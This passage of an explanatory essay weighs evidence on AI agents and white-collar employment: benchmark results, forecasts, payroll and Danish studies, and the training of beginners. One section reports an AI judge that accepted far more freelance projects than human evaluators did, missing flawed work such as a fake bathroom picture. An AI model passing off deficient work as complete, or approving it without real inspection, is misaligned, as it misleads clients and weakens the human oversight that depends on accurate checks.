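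These results are evidence against the idea that an employer can simply put an agent into a role today, although 11 tasks at one research organisation can't represent office work in general. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 65% of its staff, because an article that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs somebody to find and fix the rest. That person may have to know the subject as well as a human author would. However, agents are improving quickly. AI failed every task in an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job.

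The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel had offered one explanation for such results in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that language models don't get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does over the first months. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes on it to the next student, who has never played.

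The comparison works best for skills that nobody can put into words. It works less well for much of what a clerk learns, such as which customers want their invoices on the 25th, because a written note can pass that on. The navigators' three-minute rule also shows that an organisation can spare its members some of the learning, since no plotter has to rediscover the rule. An employer could likewise put what one agent learns into checklists, templates and software for the next, but only if a person or an agent notices what is worth recording.

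Agents can now correct their own work within an assignment. In the July tests on the Remote Labor Index, a second agent inspected each product as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved the results. A benchmark of separate projects can't measure whether an agent's tenth project for a client goes better than its first. To find out, an employer would need to follow the same agent in the same role for months.

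### A company made of copies

But Patel also argued, in a January 2025 essay, that people who expect human-level AI underestimate how different the world would look because they picture everyone having a clever assistant. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He argues that its advantages would come less from the intelligence of each AI than from AIs being digital, which allows them to be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

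Copying an agent would spare an organisation the constant training of newcomers that Seifert and Hutchins saw in navy teams. It might also have helped Naur's second group of programmers. They could have started with all the understanding they lacked if an agent had built it up in a form that could be copied.

How much labour that saves depends on how much of the knowledge is local. Suppose a chain of 200 bakeries needs an agent in each shop's office, and it takes three weeks to teach an agent the job. Two of those weeks cover things that are the same everywhere, and one covers the particular shop. Training 200 people separately would take 600 weeks. With copies, the chain pays for the common part once:

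$$2 + 200 \times 1 = 202 \text{ weeks}$$

Three weeks would be enough if everything were the same in every shop. Copying saves less when more of the work is local, so it should help most in businesses with many similar branches and least in cases like the Palau, where the crew had to work out a new routine for one harbour and one broken compass.

Patel's two arguments are connected, because a company has little local knowledge to copy as long as its agents learn little on the job. Once they learn well, whatever one agent learns can reach all the others, and the company could improve much faster than one staffed by people.

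Large teams of agents already exist. Anthropic announced in November that its new model had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and Hinchcliffe adds that the system consisted of roughly 1,000 agents. That is impressive coordination, but the problem suited it unusually well because software can check each piece of a formal proof, so no agent has to trust another's work. Most companies have no such check for a floor plan or a sales letter.

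Without such a check, agents have to judge one another's work, and so far they have done it badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it accepted about as much work from earlier models as human evaluators did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had recognised every good project, a company that relied on it would have sent its clients at least

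$$\frac{17.9 - 6.25}{17.9} \approx 65\%$$

unacceptable work. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and look at it, and agents were still poor at using that kind of software. The AI that did the work and the AI that checked it had the same weakness. A company made of copies would have to find some source of independent evidence, like the navigators' third bearing line.

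This problem is probably at least partly temporary. The judge overrated the best models but still ranked them all in nearly the right order, and agents that get better at using design software should also get better at inspecting designs. A company could also keep a few people to check samples of the work.

A new company would also avoid much of what slowed AT&T down, because it wouldn't have to keep an old system running while converting to a new one. Customers' habits, licences and liability for mistakes would still give existing companies some protection, but this protection would cover their employees only until those companies saw a reason to copy the newcomer.

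### Two outlooks and what would favour each

Today's failures are a weak basis for judging what AI will be able to do, because such judgements have been badly wrong before. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

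People also adopted AI faster than forecasters expected. Most had predicted that workers would use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but workers used it for 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

But Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. Even the forecasters who misjudged what AI could do were right about this, which fits the view that something other than AI's ability is limiting its effects.

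Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, so its effects could still be large. Their new essay gives an example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how the trials could be made faster, whereas critics of AI hype often only point out the delay.

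They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The contrast between the Fermat proof and the freelance judge fits that pattern. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because people have to judge whether an animation or a ring design is good enough, yet scores have risen about as fast as anyone could have expected.

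In their view, displacement will come later but will not necessarily be small. A hospital, bank or ministry that reorganises may need far fewer people afterwards. Agents could also do some of the work of reorganising, such as connecting old databases or rewriting procedures. They would find it harder to negotiate with a regulator or persuade a department to give up its budget.

The two outlooks mostly agree about what has happened so far, so another record score on a benchmark wouldn't decide between them. Comparing similar companies that use the same models would be more informative. Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace if, even after two or three new generations of models, the companies that redesigned their work need much less labour than before while the others hardly change. But if agents start to pass tests like Epoch's and ordinary employers then need fewer people within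 months, without redesigning anything, AI's ability was the main limit. In that case, the fast forecasts that have done well on benchmarks would deserve more weight on jobs too.

The signs of Patel's company of copies would be different. Existing employers might not change how they work until a competitor with very few employees began to take their customers. An accountancy or insurance firm that served as many clients as its rivals with a twentieth of the staff would be a much more convincing first case than a small software company, because small software teams could reach millions of users long before AI agents existed.

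## Employment so far, compared with the forecasts

AI hasn't caused mass unemployment in the United States or Denmark, but young Americans are finding it harder to get into the occupations where AI can do the most. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Matt Robinson traces such warnings back to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine, fearing it would turn her subjects into beggars. He thinks forecasters often move too quickly from what a machine can do to what will happen to jobs. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so it's too early to tell whether he was wrong.

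### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure score and compares the top two fifths with the other three.

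Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%. In the less exposed occupations it rose by about 10%. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in the whole sample.

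The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups of occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The best hint that AI is involved is that employment among young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, and didn't show the same pattern where people mainly work through tasks with it. Rising interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. The decline was also steepest in states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways that affect hiring.

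Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be best at what degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

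From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points in a national survey, which could easily be chance, against 13 points in a comparable calculation from the payroll data. The two sources differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Both show a gap above 20 points in professional, information and financial services, so the finding looks fairly solid for office work in those industries. But 19% is a poor estimate for young Americans in general.

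Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to improve on exposure scores by adding data on how people use Claude. A task counts towards their measure only if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated uses count fully and the rest count half. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but coverage by their measure is 33%.

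They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% whose work showed no measurable use of Claude. The difference hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%.

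The unemployment rate can miss new entrants, however, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and some have never had one. So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. This group started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, gone back to college or found work elsewhere. Both researchers work for Anthropic, but their unemployment results give little support to its chief executive's forecast.

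### Counting jobs that nobody was hired for

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million such jobs instead of the expected 33.4 million. The United States has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers were never laid off: "They're not being hired in the first place."

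How many jobs are missing depends on the trend one extends. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used the years 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9% a year, and got a figure twice as high. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist. Some of the difference may come from which industries each estimate includes, but the choice of trend matters a great deal. If there were 30 million jobs in 2019, seven more years of growth at 1% or at 1.9% would give, in millions,

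$$30 \times 1.010^7 \approx 32.2 \qquad\qquad 30 \times 1.019^7 \approx 34.2$$

so less than one percentage point of annual growth creates or removes two million missing jobs.

According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Companies that took on three years' worth of staff in 2021 would have hired few people afterwards even without AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, while their output kept growing. The peak came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. AI could explain the rising output from fewer people, but so could companies finding that they had overhired.

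### A decline that started early

Frank and colleagues make this objection about timing in much more detail in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly claims for unemployment insurance up to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. If AI were the cause, the risk should have risen faster after the release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Once the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more about the risk of unemployment.

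They also followed graduates through more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022, and a change to American tax law that year made developing software more expensive.

Unemployment claims are a poor measure of the decline seen in the payroll data, though, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. In the payroll data, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and returned employment to its relative level in 2018 and 2019, leaving about 17 that the boom can't explain. The gap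 also kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising. Frank and colleagues therefore have a strong case that AI didn't start the decline, but a weaker case that AI hasn't prolonged it.

### Danish workplaces that did and didn't encourage AI

All of these American studies compare occupations. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could compare people and workplaces that use AI with similar ones that don't. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accountants, journalists and software developers. They matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then checked whether these had diverged between the two groups since ChatGPT's release.

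The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI every day, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at 3%. Since 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job, little of it would show up as shorter hours. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, and this rose to about 17% where employers actively supported AI. These new tasks, in workplaces where employment and pay stayed the same, are good evidence for Hutchins's claim that a new tool changes what people do.

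Denmark also has fewer young people entering exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged AI didn't cut their hiring of young people any more than workplaces that did nothing. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but the records end in December 2024, before most employers had agents that could carry out long tasks. The comparison can also miss effects on workplaces that don't use AI, for example if a company delays hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or loses clients to a competitor that uses AI.

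### How far the forecasts are from the record

If AI caused the whole 11% fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations, and employment kept falling at the same rate until mid-2030, the total fall would reach about 22%, well short of the half that Amodei forecast. The comparison is rough because his forecast covers entry-level white-collar jobs rather than people of a certain age. AI is also improving too quickly to safely assume a steady rate. But job losses would now have to accelerate sharply for his forecast to come true. The same applies to a scenario from the research group Hiring Lab, reported by HR Dive, in which unemployment in the information sector reaches 21.2% by 2032.

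Economists have overestimated this kind of vulnerability before. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Exposure scores have been better at identifying the occupations where young people would have trouble than at predicting how many jobs would be lost. Even their success in identifying those occupations is uncertain, because the same occupations had begun to weaken before ChatGPT.

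### Three explanations for the same figures

Robinson lists questions economists now ask, including whether a task can be separated from the job, what happens to the remaining human work, and whether workers move into new roles. Depending on the answers, employment could have held up so far because the tasks AI can do are hard to separate from the rest of the job, because employers are slow to adopt AI, or because employers adjust by hiring less. Each explanation implies a different outlook for employment.

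| Main reason | People already in the job | New entrants | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are hard to detach | Stay, and spend more time on other tasks | Still in demand, unless beginners do the tasks that are easy to detach | Steady, or higher if the remaining work needs scarce skills |
| Employers adopt slowly | Little change now, losses later | Little change now, losses later | Little change until adoption spreads |
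| Employers hire less | Stay until they choose to leave | Fewer openings already | Steady for staff, perhaps lower for beginners competing for fewer posts |

Employment and pay have held steady for experienced workers, which fits every row and so doesn't help to choose between the explanations. The weak hiring of young people fits the last row best, but it would also appear if beginners' tasks were the easiest to detach. Interest rates, remote work or the pandemic may also have caused some of the weak hiring.

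Other evidence gives each explanation some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) examines AI at American companies from 2010 to 2023, mostly before chatbots. An occupation's share of a company's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years when AI could do more of its tasks on average, for a typical difference in exposure. The share rose by about 7.5% when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, as expected if workers moved their effort to their other tasks. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, which offset much of the loss.

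The difference between 94% and 33% in computer and mathematical work is evidence for slow adoption. But Robinson cites research that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. So if slow adoption explains the figures, it must be because employers who have started using AI are slow to use it deeply.

The payroll records are the main evidence for reduced hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. However, in a survey of nearly 1,500 executives, 46% of the employers that had at least explored AI said they hired more entry-level staff in 2025, and 13% said they hired fewer, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Percentages of employers are a poor measure of the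 number of jobs, though, because one bank that stops recruiting graduates can offset dozens of small firms that each hire one more.

One employer can fit all three explanations at once. An insurer might use AI for the simple claims on which trainees used to start, keep its negotiators because nobody can separate their paperwork from their dealings with customers, and not yet have touched its legal department. Its total headcount would barely move. Suppose it has 100 employees, a tenth of them leave each year, and it replaces only half of those who go. After five years it has

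$$100 \times 0.95^5 \approx 77$$

employees without having laid anyone off. A lack of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't displacing work. Cutting jobs this way is also slow, because the company can shrink only as fast as people leave.

Telling the explanations apart would require records from 2026 onwards of what each company uses AI for, matched to its hiring by age. If limited adoption has held back job losses, they should spread to experienced workers as companies use AI more deeply. If experienced workers' employment holds steady at companies that have used AI agents throughout the business for years, the difficulty of detaching tasks becomes the better explanation.

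### Who trains the beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people have written down and can teach in a classroom, but makes knowledge gained from practice more valuable. Experienced workers have done better in occupations that depend on practice, which fits this idea. But beginners get their practice by doing the simple work that AI is now taking over.

AI could make training beginners more expensive for employers, who might then stop offering it. Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm £40,000 a year in pay and supervision, and does routine work that would otherwise cost £35,000. The firm is effectively paying £5,000 for her training. If AI can do the same work for £5,000, her training costs £35,000, and she may still take her skills to another firm afterwards. Hiring someone another firm has already trained would be cheaper. NPower (2026), a charity that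 trains people for technology jobs, finds that employers now want two to three years of experience from early-career recruits. Those who are hired may learn less. The Business-Higher Education Forum's *AI's Impact on Early Talent* reports that 77% of entry-level workers say employers expect more of them because of AI, despite fewer chances to develop their skills.

Surgeons faced this problem earlier, with robots that weren't AI. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane describes two years of observing trainees in open and robotic surgery at five sites, followed by interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part from the beginning and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console and can do most of an operation alone, so trainees in the study mainly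 watched.

Only a minority of trainees became competent at robotic surgery, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training, rehearsed outside the operating theatre, and took opportunities to operate with little expert supervision. The robot hadn't replaced any surgeons, but it had made a helper unnecessary, and trainees learned by helping, just as the navy's future plotters learned by taking bearings. Beane studied how trainees learned rather than how patients fared, so his work can't show whether operations later became less safe. But trainees in open surgery were learning well by the traditional method, so it is hard to blame the trainees themselves.

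An experiment with programmers found a similar loss when AI did the work directly. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. That group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster either. But those who used it to understand the code, instead of just having it write it, learned much more. The study covered one short session, so it can't show how much less a programmer would learn over two years in a job.

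Simulators and AI tutors could replace some of the lost practice. Airlines use simulators to teach experienced pilots to fly a new type of aircraft, and Beane's successful trainees used them too, but also needed real operations. According to an essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review, AI could give more people a way to gain and prove experience. For instance, an accounting firm could have trainees prepare last year's tax returns while an AI tutor questions their mistakes, at no risk to clients.

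The evidence on AI tutors suggests that their design matters a lot. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave AI to nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well in the exam as students without AI. Today's tutors are built on much stronger models, so they may do better.

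A simulator also teaches standard procedures better than it teaches people to work with particular colleagues, which Seifert and Hutchins thought people generally had to learn on the job. The accounting trainee can practise on old returns, but she won't hear a client hesitate when asked about a second bank account. Practice on finished cases earns the firm nothing, so somebody still has to pay her while she learns.
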